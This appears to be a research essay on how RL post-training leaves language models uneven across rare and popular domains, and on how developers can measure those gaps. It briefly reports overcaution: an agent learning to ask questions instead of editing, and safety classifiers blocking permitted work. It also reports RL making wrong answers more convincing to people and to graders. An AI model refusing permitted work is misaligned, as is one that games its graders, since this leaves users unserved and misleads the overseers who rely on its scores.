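*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related approach, rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during RL. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included maths problems, and it isn't clear that learning to abstain on maths would carry over to Welsh history.

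For this to work well, the model needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a 70% probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce good calibration. But readers don't see these probabilities, and a model could state a date it gave a 1% probability as plainly as one it gave 99%.

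### Do models abstain more where they know less?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that distinguishes not knowing an answer from guessing one. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Only an expert would be likely to know the answers, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

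The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among a model's wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By April 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 33.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best net score was 54 by November 2026. The table compares two models from the launch with two recent ones. Some of its figures are calculated from the published scores.

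| Model | Version of test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Answering more questions correctly and guessing less are separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in the 2026 test, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had somewhat lower accuracy but made far fewer errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%.

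This difference would matter most on rare topics. Suppose each model's hallucination rate were the same across subjects. Fable 5.1 would then answer about 7% of questions wrongly on a subject where it got 90% right, and about 55% wrongly on a subject where it got 20% right. Gemini 4 Carbon would answer about 1% and 9% wrongly.

The hallucination rate may well vary by subject, though. Artificial Analysis charts results by domain, but as net scores relative to other models, so we can't use them to check whether a model abstains more where it knows less. A model that got half of the law questions right and half wrong would have a net score of zero in law. It would also have a net score of zero in health if it got 10% of the questions right, got 10% wrong and declined the rest. Measuring that difference in caution requires separate accuracy and hallucination rates for each subject.

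These results also come from finished models, so they don't show whether RL caused the guessing or reduced it. Chatbots with web search should do better on many of these questions, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on this test 10% of the company's overall index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. With those weights, a model that gets 60% of questions right and has a 10% hallucination rate would gain from one more guess only if that guess had at least a 59% chance of being right. A developer who wants to rank high on the index therefore now has a reason to train its models to abstain when unsure.

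### Could RL make models too cautious instead?

Badhe and colleagues claim that RL from human feedback makes models hedge on obscure questions, but their evidence is thin. They cite no source for the claim. They cite four papers in the sentences just after it, but none is mainly about obscure questions. The papers cover training a helpful and harmless assistant, the effects of RL from human feedback on generalisation and diversity, the abilities models lose in such training, and instruction tuning with GPT-4.

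The survey's introduction makes nearly the opposite claim, that models often give fluent but false answers about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty. A later section cites Yuji Zhang and colleagues, who propose that errors increase as a subject becomes less popular but confidence doesn't fall in proportion.

The first AA-Omniscience results fit this second description much better. All 36 models were instructed to abstain if unsure, and none got more than 39% of the questions right. Yet the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of them, and the next attempted 65%. Models that generally hedged on obscure questions would have guessed far less.

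RL can still make a model too cautious if the reward encourages it, as when Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Newer models that abstain often could have this problem. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models store many facts they can't recall directly, so some of Gemini 4 Carbon's abstentions may be on questions it could have answered with more thought. A developer could check by asking the model for its best guess on every question it declined. If 60% of those guesses were right, the model would be abstaining too often for most users, but if only 5% were right, the caution would be sensible.

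## How uneven are today's deployed models across domains?

The models of 2026 are still uneven, but a topic's popularity doesn't always predict where they are weak. The strongest coding agents can solve short problems in programming languages that hardly anyone uses, if they can run their code. But models still lose much of the meaning when translating into Fijian, and agents complete fewer tasks in Japanese or Hindi than in English.

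A fair comparison keeps the task the same and changes only how common the domain is. If a model scores 90% on a maths exam and 40% on a law exam, the law exam may be harder. Translating the same problems into several languages mostly avoids this difference in difficulty, so the best evidence comes from comparisons between programming languages and between human languages.

### Rare programming languages

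Q is a programming language that financial firms use to analyse market data, and it has far less public code than Python. *Technical Report* (2025), from Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a test of 136 standard coding exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best commercial model in the comparison, wrote a correct Q program on the first try for 27.2% of them. It succeeded 90.4% of the time when translating Q programs into Python, so it could read Q much better than write it.

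Missing context caused part of Claude's difficulty with the programming language Q. With four attempts per exercise, Claude solved 39.7% of the exercises. Feedback after each failure raised this to 54.4%, and adding a short guide to Q with example programs raised it to 66.9%.

The Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect team then trained open Qwen2.5 models on Q, first with more pretraining, then with example solutions and finally with RL. The best model reached 59% on the first try, while the largest had scored 6.6% before this training. But the exercises and their solutions came from Python. The team noticed that its models often answered general questions about Q better after the extra pretraining than after the later stages, which had taught them to write Q as if it were Python. The observation is informal, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with other rare subjects by adding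 prompts that don't resemble what people in the field do.

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same 227 hard tasks in nine languages:

| Languages | Public GitHub projects per language | Tasks solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7–21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200–981,000 | 27–84% |
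| Gleam, MoonBit | 400–2,900 | 0–1% |

These models, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, but the cause of their lowest scores, on Gleam and MoonBit, is unusually clear. The models had seen almost no code in either language, because both languages had their first stable releases around or after the end of the models' training data, at least for the three models with known dates. The choice of RL prompts therefore can't be the main reason for these scores.

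More pretraining on the little code available brought the scores on Gleam and MoonBit to about 15%. Giagnorio and colleagues then calculated how post-training had changed the original model's weights and added those changes to the model with the extra pretraining. This raised the scores above 25%. The post-training had presumably included almost no Gleam or MoonBit, yet it helped with both once the model had learned the basics from pretraining.

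### What tools change

Newer models do just as badly in rare programming languages if they can't run their code. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems, from adding two numbers to counting primes. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five esoteric languages, even with full documentation and feedback from failed programs. These languages included Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning.

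Scarce training data is one likely reason for the gap. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. They also argue that no company has a commercial reason to include the rare languages in post-training. But their inventors made these languages awkward on purpose, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from rarity.

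Models working as agents got completely different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (Python projects) | Average of four esoteric languages |
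|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had averaged about 2% on these four languages when it had to write each program from the documentation in a single attempt. Most of its apparent weakness therefore came from not having tools or further attempts.

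The best agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. Long Brainfuck programs are hard to keep track of because they have no named variables, so the agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 bytes long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this approach, the number of Brainfuck problems Opus solved fell from 64 of 80 to 27, and the number GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29.

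Here, skill in a very common domain helped in a rare one, but this doesn't happen automatically. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems after being told about the strategy, but solved 64 when given a library of ready-made Python helpers. With the same library, Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Size, pretraining and RL on long coding tasks could all contribute to the difference between agents, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the closed models' training.

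The six agents in the table score within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but differ by as much as 88 points on the esoteric languages. A mainstream test would therefore be a poor way for a company with its own private programming language to choose between them.

Programming is a favourable case, however, because an agent can run its program and immediately see whether it works. An agent answering a question about a small island state's fishing law can search for the text, but it has no comparable way to check its interpretation.

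### Human languages

Translation quality closely follows how much text a language has on the web. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, for the language-services company RWS. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back. Three other models compared the result with the original and scored how much meaning was preserved.

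On the 50 hardest sentences, the average score was 0.88 out of 1 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across 29 languages, the score had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, which therefore accounts for about 74% of the variation in scores between languages.

That fits the pretraining explanation well, but post-training could contribute too. The languages with the most text are mostly the ones that, according to Burkert and colleagues, get dedicated post-training from every major lab. Korean and Arabic could help separate the two causes, because they get this training despite having less web text than Czech and Indonesian, which don't get it. The quality of the text may matter as well. Maltese scores about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest web shares. Burkert and colleagues attribute this partly to the carefully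 translated documents available for an official EU language.

The gap between languages has narrowed quickly. Between models released in 2024 and those released by mid-2026, the average for the ten least-resourced languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The average for the best-resourced languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, but it had much less room to improve.

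Burkert and colleagues' grammar test shows how a hard test can make a model look weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 at spotting errors in sentences that linguists had selected because other models had misjudged them. It scored 0.94 on ordinary errors.

Agents also do worse outside English, even in languages with plenty of text. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks set on a simulated phone, with apps such as email and a calendar, into ten languages: Mandarin, Japanese, Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and Italian. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

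| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

With only one attempt, Claude's gap was 14 points.

Some of this gap comes from the test. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that Claude's mistakes account for 55% of its gap, bad translations of the tasks for 35%, and grading errors for 10%. In one task about the titles of calendar events, the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions used words for job titles. Applying the 55% to the 14-point gap attributes about eight points to Claude's mistakes.

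In other languages, Claude more often took the wrong number of actions or wrote a poor final reply, but it was no more likely to get quantities wrong. RL on agent tasks written mostly in English could produce this pattern, since the model would be proficient in German but have little training in acting on German instructions. Translation can also remove clues about what the user wants. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark plurals, so agents sometimes did more than the user had asked.

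Caciolai and colleagues say that larger models don't close the gap between English and other languages. In the Qwen 3.5 family, it grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model tested to 12.7 in the largest. But scores rose in every language. Their figures imply that the other languages averaged about 55% of the English score in the smallest model and 60% in the largest, so the gap shrank slightly relative to the English score.

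### Where the language gap is small

Leading models lose fewer points in less common languages when questions have short answers. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on maths in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. On questions about a passage, the drop was larger, from 87.9 to 81.7. *HealMed* (2026) reports that five proprietary models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower on medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages that are more widely written. Qwen3-32B, the best of the other models, scored 21.7 points lower.

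Near-perfect scores can hide a gap, though. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models solved nearly all the simple algorithmic tasks in every language. Differences appeared only on more complex tasks, and they were largest in Tamil and Telugu. A harder maths test might therefore reveal a bigger drop for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Supplying the relevant information seems to help as well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same questions about articles in 18 languages. The average gap between Portuguese, the baseline, and the less widely written languages was just 0.016. The models could find the answers in the articles, so they had to understand each language but not recall rare facts from it.

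Even when a model's accuracy falls only moderately, its confidence may not fall as much. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on matching questions in English and other languages. On one test of whether one statement follows from another, accuracy was 9.8 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 4.0 points lower. On average across the tests, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy.

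The clearest language gap in post-training is in safety training. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few widely written languages. Safety training concerns dangerous requests, but if the rest of post-training is similarly concentrated in English, that could help explain why agents follow instructions less well in other languages.

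### Professional work

Comparing professions is much harder because nobody can give a model the same task in law and in chip design. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is still the most popular general test of professional work, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). *GDPx* calls GDPval inadequate for current models because it was created before AI agents were common.

Kan and colleagues' test, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, covers 11 domains. The best model scored only 12% overall. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and AI research; and Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering. Models from the same family sometimes had similar strengths and weaknesses, which could be explained by the developer's choice of training data and RL tasks or by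 its safety rules.

Those rules clearly affect some results. Safety classifiers, which can block requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some domains. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Carbon probably leads in biology because its classifiers are weaker. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but more training on biology wouldn't fix that.

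Almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of their tasks, though too little RL on legal work would also fit the result. When every model scores zero in a domain, the test can't show whether the models are slightly too weak or far too weak. It also can't show that models are worse at law than at chip design, because the legal tasks may just be harder.

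GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance because Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced models pay off quickly. They credit recent improvements in specialised tests largely to companies that build RL environments. If those companies concentrate on the same profitable sectors, models could get less training in a sector such as insurance, and there could also be no test to reveal the weakness.

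### Is simulation the real dividing line?

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) offers a different explanation for the unevenness, based on the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulated training environment and the real world. A robot that learns to walk in simulation can then walk in reality because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is harder because a small error in simulating the grip can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

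Lee argues that programming, like walking, can be simulated accurately. Python follows exact rules, so a program that works in training will usually work elsewhere. The same applies to mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. But lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

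This is close to Karpathy's argument that models improve most where a program can check the answers, but Lee asks for more than a reliable check. A developer could score simulated sales calls accurately and still train a model badly if the simulated customers don't behave like real ones.

If performance depended only on a topic's popularity in RL, models should be good at advice about a difficult relative and bad at Brainfuck. If simulation matters most, as Lee argues, they should be good at Brainfuck, which has exact rules and an interpreter, and weaker at the advice. GPT-5.4's 99.7% on esoteric programming languages fits Lee's explanation much better. Simulation explains the gap between English and Japanese less well, because Caciolai and colleagues used the same simulated phone for both.

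Lee's evidence for weakness outside programming and mathematics is also indirect. He points to AI's modest effect on other professions, which could partly reflect how slowly firms change or how little access they give models to their files and clients. Developers are also getting better at copying office software, so they will probably be able to simulate more work, even if realistic clients remain hard to simulate.

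### Scores usually rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Researchers call the common element a general capability factor. Epoch AI gives each model a single score on its capability index, such as 146 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) and 155 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). Such a score is useful only if different abilities tend to improve together.

The results for rare languages partly support this. Across Sharma and colleagues' six coding agents, scores on esoteric languages have a correlation of about 0.71 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, 0.86 with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and 0.42 with LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Six agents are too few for precise estimates. With many more models, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between translation and spotting grammatical errors, so a model's translation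 score only moderately predicts how well it spots those errors.

But benchmark scores can rise together while every model remains uneven. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on common topics and 30%, 40% and 50% on rare ones. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet each model has a 40-point gap. A general factor is evidence that progress spreads across domains, but we can learn little from it about the size of the remaining gaps.

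Translation into Fijian and Quechua is improving quickly, which counts against the strongest version of the worry, that newer models are improving only on popular topics. But newer models also differ in size and pretraining, so this improvement doesn't show that RL on common tasks helped with rare languages.

Outsiders can't tell how much of any of these gaps in the leading closed models comes from RL, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release checkpoints from just before RL. Researchers can instead study open models whose developers publish such checkpoints, but the gaps in those models may have different causes. On *HealMed*'s medical questions, the open model Qwen3-32B lost about four times as many points in less widely written languages as the worst-affected proprietary model.

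## How can a developer find out where a model is weak?

A developer can test the checkpoints from just before and just after RL on each subject separately. An overall score isn't enough, especially if it weights subjects by how often users ask about them.

Imagine a test with 100 domains. Ten popular domains carry 80% of the traffic and 90 rare ones share the other 20%. RL makes the model much better at the popular domains and slightly worse at the rare ones:

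| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Score in each popular domain | 70% | 90% |
| Score in each rare domain | 50% | 48% |
| Average weighted by traffic | 66% | 81.6% |
| Unweighted average of the 100 domains | 52% | 52.2% |

The traffic-weighted score rises by almost 16 points, although 90 of the 100 domains get worse. A typical request does get a better answer, but the score barely reflects how well the model serves someone who works in one of the rare fields. The unweighted average also rises slightly, because ten gains of 20 points outweigh 90 losses of 2. To see the problem, the developer needs to count the domains that got worse and look at the median change, which here is −2 points.

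Averages hide large differences in real tests as well. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the MATH test in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

### Step 1: List the domains without looking at traffic

A list of topics based on traffic can include only what people already ask about. If a model gives bad answers about fishing law, people who need help with it may stop asking, and the subject will then look even less important than it is.

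A developer is safer starting from a classification made for another purpose, such as a government's list of occupations or the Dewey Decimal system for libraries. An occupational list leaves out hobbies and family problems, and a library's list leaves out practical tasks such as filling in a customs form, so a developer probably needs both. Language should be a separate column, since a model could be good at tax questions in English and bad at them in Welsh.

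Asking a language model to write the whole list is risky because it may favor well-known topics. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) noticed that their model tended to do this in early trials for *AutoBencher*. Having a model divide up domains that are already on the list should be safer. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which language models split a domain into narrower capabilities and write tasks for each. The system then chooses which capabilities would be most informative to test.

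Testing the narrower divisions of a domain matters because the domain can look well covered when most studies test only one skill within it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) found this by sorting research on language models into 91 narrow skills. A law test made up of contract questions would be a poor guide to how well a model handles fishing law.

Developers can also look for topics missing from the tests they already use. Bohacek and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of concepts that can then be labeled. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded how strongly the benchmarks activated each concept. English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts, while the benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including some about law.

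The method can't detect a gap in a subject that has no concept of its own in the autoencoder. I expect this to be common for very rare subjects, because the autoencoder also learns from a sample of text.

### Step 2: Measure each domain's share of use and of training

The developer now needs to know how much people use the model in each domain, ideally without employees reading private conversations. Anthropic built a system called *Clio* for this kind of work (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones, and has a model write a title for each group. Finally, it arranges the groups into broader categories.

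Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, and it sorted 94% of them into the correct one of 20 broad categories. They estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

But Clio is a poor tool for finding rare topics. To protect privacy, it deletes groups with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour and may group unusual topics badly.

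Even a low error rate can make the figures for a rare domain unreliable. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are about Welsh history, and the system wrongly files 0.2% of the others under that heading, the "Welsh history" group would gain about 200 conversations. Two-thirds of the group would then be about something else.

A developer can partly avoid these problems by having a model sort conversations into the list from step 1 and report only the totals. People should check a sample from each rare domain, under the same access rules that Anthropic uses for its safety investigations.

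The developer should then sort the RL prompts in the same way. Popularity and training often go together, but the most useful domains for a test are those where they don't:

| | Many RL prompts | Few RL prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Popular with users | Fixing Python errors | Holiday plans |
| Rare among users | Competition maths | Welsh history |

Python is both more popular than Welsh history and more heavily trained, so comparing only those two can't show which difference matters. The developer can also test competition maths, which has many training prompts but is less popular with users, and holiday plans, which are popular but have few training prompts. If competition maths improves as much as Python, and holiday plans improve as little as Welsh history, the number of training prompts matters more than popularity. The developer should also record how many prompts produced a mixture of good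 and bad answers, since the rest add little to training.

### Step 3: Estimate what the sample missed

Any sample of traffic will miss some topics. The developer can estimate how much traffic those topics account for using a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

share of traffic in unseen topics ≈ topics seen exactly once / queries in the sample

If 1,200 of 10,000 sampled queries are on topics that appear only once, about 12% of all traffic is on topics missing from the sample. This is because each of those 1,200 queries is on a topic that the other 9,999 don't include, so a new query should also have about a 12% chance of being on a topic that the sample doesn't include.

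The estimate covers the amount of traffic, not the number of topics, so the 12% could be spread over 2,000 topics or 50,000. It also depends on how narrowly the developer defines a topic. If topics were as broad as all of history, hardly any would appear just once. The developer should take only one query from each user, because someone who asks ten questions about the same obscure subject would make it look more common than it is.

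A developer can't get the number of topics seen once from Clio's finished output, because Clio has already deleted the small groups. The developer would have to count those topics before that deletion, but could keep only the total and discard the topics' names. The total would reveal very little about anyone.

The missing traffic also makes the overall score less certain. If the 81.6% in the example covered only topics in the sample, and the other 12% of traffic was on topics outside it, the true score could be anywhere from about 72% to 84%.

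### Step 4: Write comparable questions for each domain

A random sample of user requests would contain very few questions on each rare domain, so the developer has to decide in advance how many to include from each one. Experts should write or check the questions and their answers. This is expensive, but without it the developer could easily take a wrong answer as a sign of a weak model when the question itself was bad.

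Questions in different domains should also be about equally difficult, as judged by something other than the model's own accuracy. Matching questions on that accuracy would remove the gap the developer is trying to measure.

One option is ADeLe, a method from researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with ratings on 18 scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings describe the reasoning and knowledge a fully competent person or system would need to answer correctly, so they don't depend on any particular model's performance. A developer could use the ratings to pair a Welsh history question with an American history question that needs a similar amount of reasoning.

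It will be harder to judge how specialised a piece of knowledge is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the paper that introduced ADeLe, uses language models to do the rating, and the models could give wrong ratings in subjects where they are weak. Experts should therefore check the ratings for rare domains too.

Matching difficulty matters less for measuring what RL changed, because the checkpoints from before and after RL answer the same questions. It still helps, because a model that starts at 95% accuracy has little room to improve, and one that starts at 2% may be too weak to show any change.

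### Step 5: Compare the checkpoints from before and after RL

The developer gives both checkpoints the same questions, instructions and tools, and records wrong answers separately from "I don't know". The difficulty is asking enough questions. If each checkpoint answers a different random set, the number of questions each one needs is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy and d is the change the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. With accuracy near 50% and a change of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 questions per checkpoint.

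For 90 rare domains, that would come to more than 141,000 expert-checked questions. The drop in the worked example is only 2 points, and detecting it would take about 9,800 questions in each domain, which no developer is likely to pay for.

Comparing the checkpoints question by question requires far fewer questions, because most of the difference between easy and hard questions cancels out. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points, and about 470 questions are enough to detect the drop. This advantage disappears if the model's answers are very erratic, because many answers change by chance. Asking each question several times and comparing the average scores would help.

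The developer can also pool the rare domains. Ninety domains with 110 questions each give 9,900 questions, enough to detect an average drop of 2 points even without comparing question by question. But gains in some domains could cancel out losses in others, so I would choose a few smaller groups, such as rare languages, local law and unusual software, before seeing any results.

In their study of 18 models, Hu and colleagues pooled results with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. It compares the odds of a right answer before and after RL within each benchmark and then combines the comparisons, which avoids treating questions from hard and easy benchmarks as one set. A fall in accuracy from 50% to 48% changes the odds from 1 to about 0.92. Their version uses only the two accuracy scores on each benchmark, so it is less precise than a test that compares answers question by question.

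Testing each domain separately also creates false alarms. If RL changed nothing in any of the 90 rare domains, four or five would still seem to have changed at the usual 5% threshold. The developer should use new questions to retest any domain that stands out before spending money on fixing it.

### When the grader doesn't know the subject

Developers often use another language model to grade open-ended answers, but that model may be as weak on a rare subject as the one it is grading.

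Suppose the grader accepts 80% of right answers in the rare domains and 30% of wrong ones. If true accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, measured accuracy will fall from 55% to 54%. The grader's errors halve the measured change, so the developer would need about four times as many questions to detect it.

A developer could even conclude that RL had helped when it had done harm. Wen and colleagues found that RL made some models' wrong answers more convincing to people. If RL also makes wrong answers more convincing to the grader, so that it accepts 40% of them instead of 30%, the measured score will rise from 55% to 59% even though fewer answers were correct.

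Experts can correct for this by marking a sample of answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Their marks show how often the grader accepts right and wrong answers, and the developer can then calculate:

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the later checkpoint, that is (0.592 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), which correctly gives 48%. If the experts had marked only answers from before RL, the developer would have used 0.30 for wrong answers and got 58%. So the experts need to mark answers from both checkpoints, and should do so separately for popular and rare domains.

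When Yang and colleagues had people check a small sample of answers, they found that their grader had overstated the gain from RL.

A model may favour answers from models like itself, and using a grader from another company helps with that. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 model with a grader from the same family, so it checked that grader against Claude Sonnet 4. But two models from different companies could both be wrong about Welsh history. Giving the grader an answer that experts have already checked is more useful, because the grader then only has to compare two texts.

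Marking parts of an answer separately can also help. *CRAFT* (2026) groups individual marking criteria instead of whole questions. A developer might then find that a model usually identifies the right law but fails to apply its exceptions, which is more specific than finding that the model is weak at law.

### Tools that search for weak spots

The procedure above tests the model in domains the developer has already listed. Several automated tools search for problems the developer hasn't thought of, or find narrower weaknesses inside a domain.

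Li and colleagues' AutoBencher has one model propose topics and write questions using Wikipedia articles. A second model answers without seeing the articles, and the first model then uses the scores to suggest harder topics. Models made 22% more errors on the resulting questions than on existing benchmarks. Gemini Pro, for example, was one of the strongest models on ordinary history tests but did worse than some much smaller models on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

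AutoBencher keeps only topics that the user considers important, and Li and colleagues suggest defining these as topics whose Wikipedia pages get more than a certain number of views. That definition would filter out less common topics. A developer looking for weaknesses on those topics could instead keep only the ones whose pages get few views.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses using questions the developer already has. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, and the system arranges similar skills into a tree. It then looks for branches where the model being tested scores unusually low. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that needed trigonometry. Training a model on newly generated data aimed at its weak branches raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times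 as much as training it on general maths data.

They also found that an apparent weakness can come from the test rather than the model. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below some much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. Many requests there were toxic, and voters had preferred the models that complied. Training GPT-4 to rank higher on that branch would have made it less safe.

EvalTree can't find a weakness in a subject that the original questions leave out. It also tests many branches without correcting for the number of tests, so some branches will look weak by luck. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of 200 topics, and each topic has 20 questions, three or four topics will score 45% or lower by chance.

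Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, checked how well such findings hold up by using half of each benchmark to find weak spots and the other half to test them again. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the correlation between EvalTree's rankings of weak spots in the two halves was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2. So for the last two models, the ranking from the first half poorly predicted the ranking from the second.

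Chen and colleagues' own method has a language model suggest several ways to divide the questions, then picks the division that best separates them by models' actual scores. Its correlations on MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The weak spots there were mostly mild, with four of the five models scoring 1 to 6 points below their overall score and the fifth scoring 12 points below.

The method also revealed changes between versions of a model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on calculations with large numbers. I would treat that figure cautiously because it is the largest of many differences and the group may be very small. Getting 7 more questions wrong out of 17 would lower the score by 41.2 points. The two versions could also differ in much more than their RL training.

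TIDE could also put several neglected subjects into one group labelled "difficult". It stops dividing a group of questions once every model fails nearly all of them, because there is no difference left to explain.

Other tools write new questions as they go. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model invent tasks for another to test it. This revealed thousands of abilities and failures, and people who checked the automatic scoring largely agreed with it. High average agreement is less reassuring on obscure subjects, because the people checking might not know the answers either.

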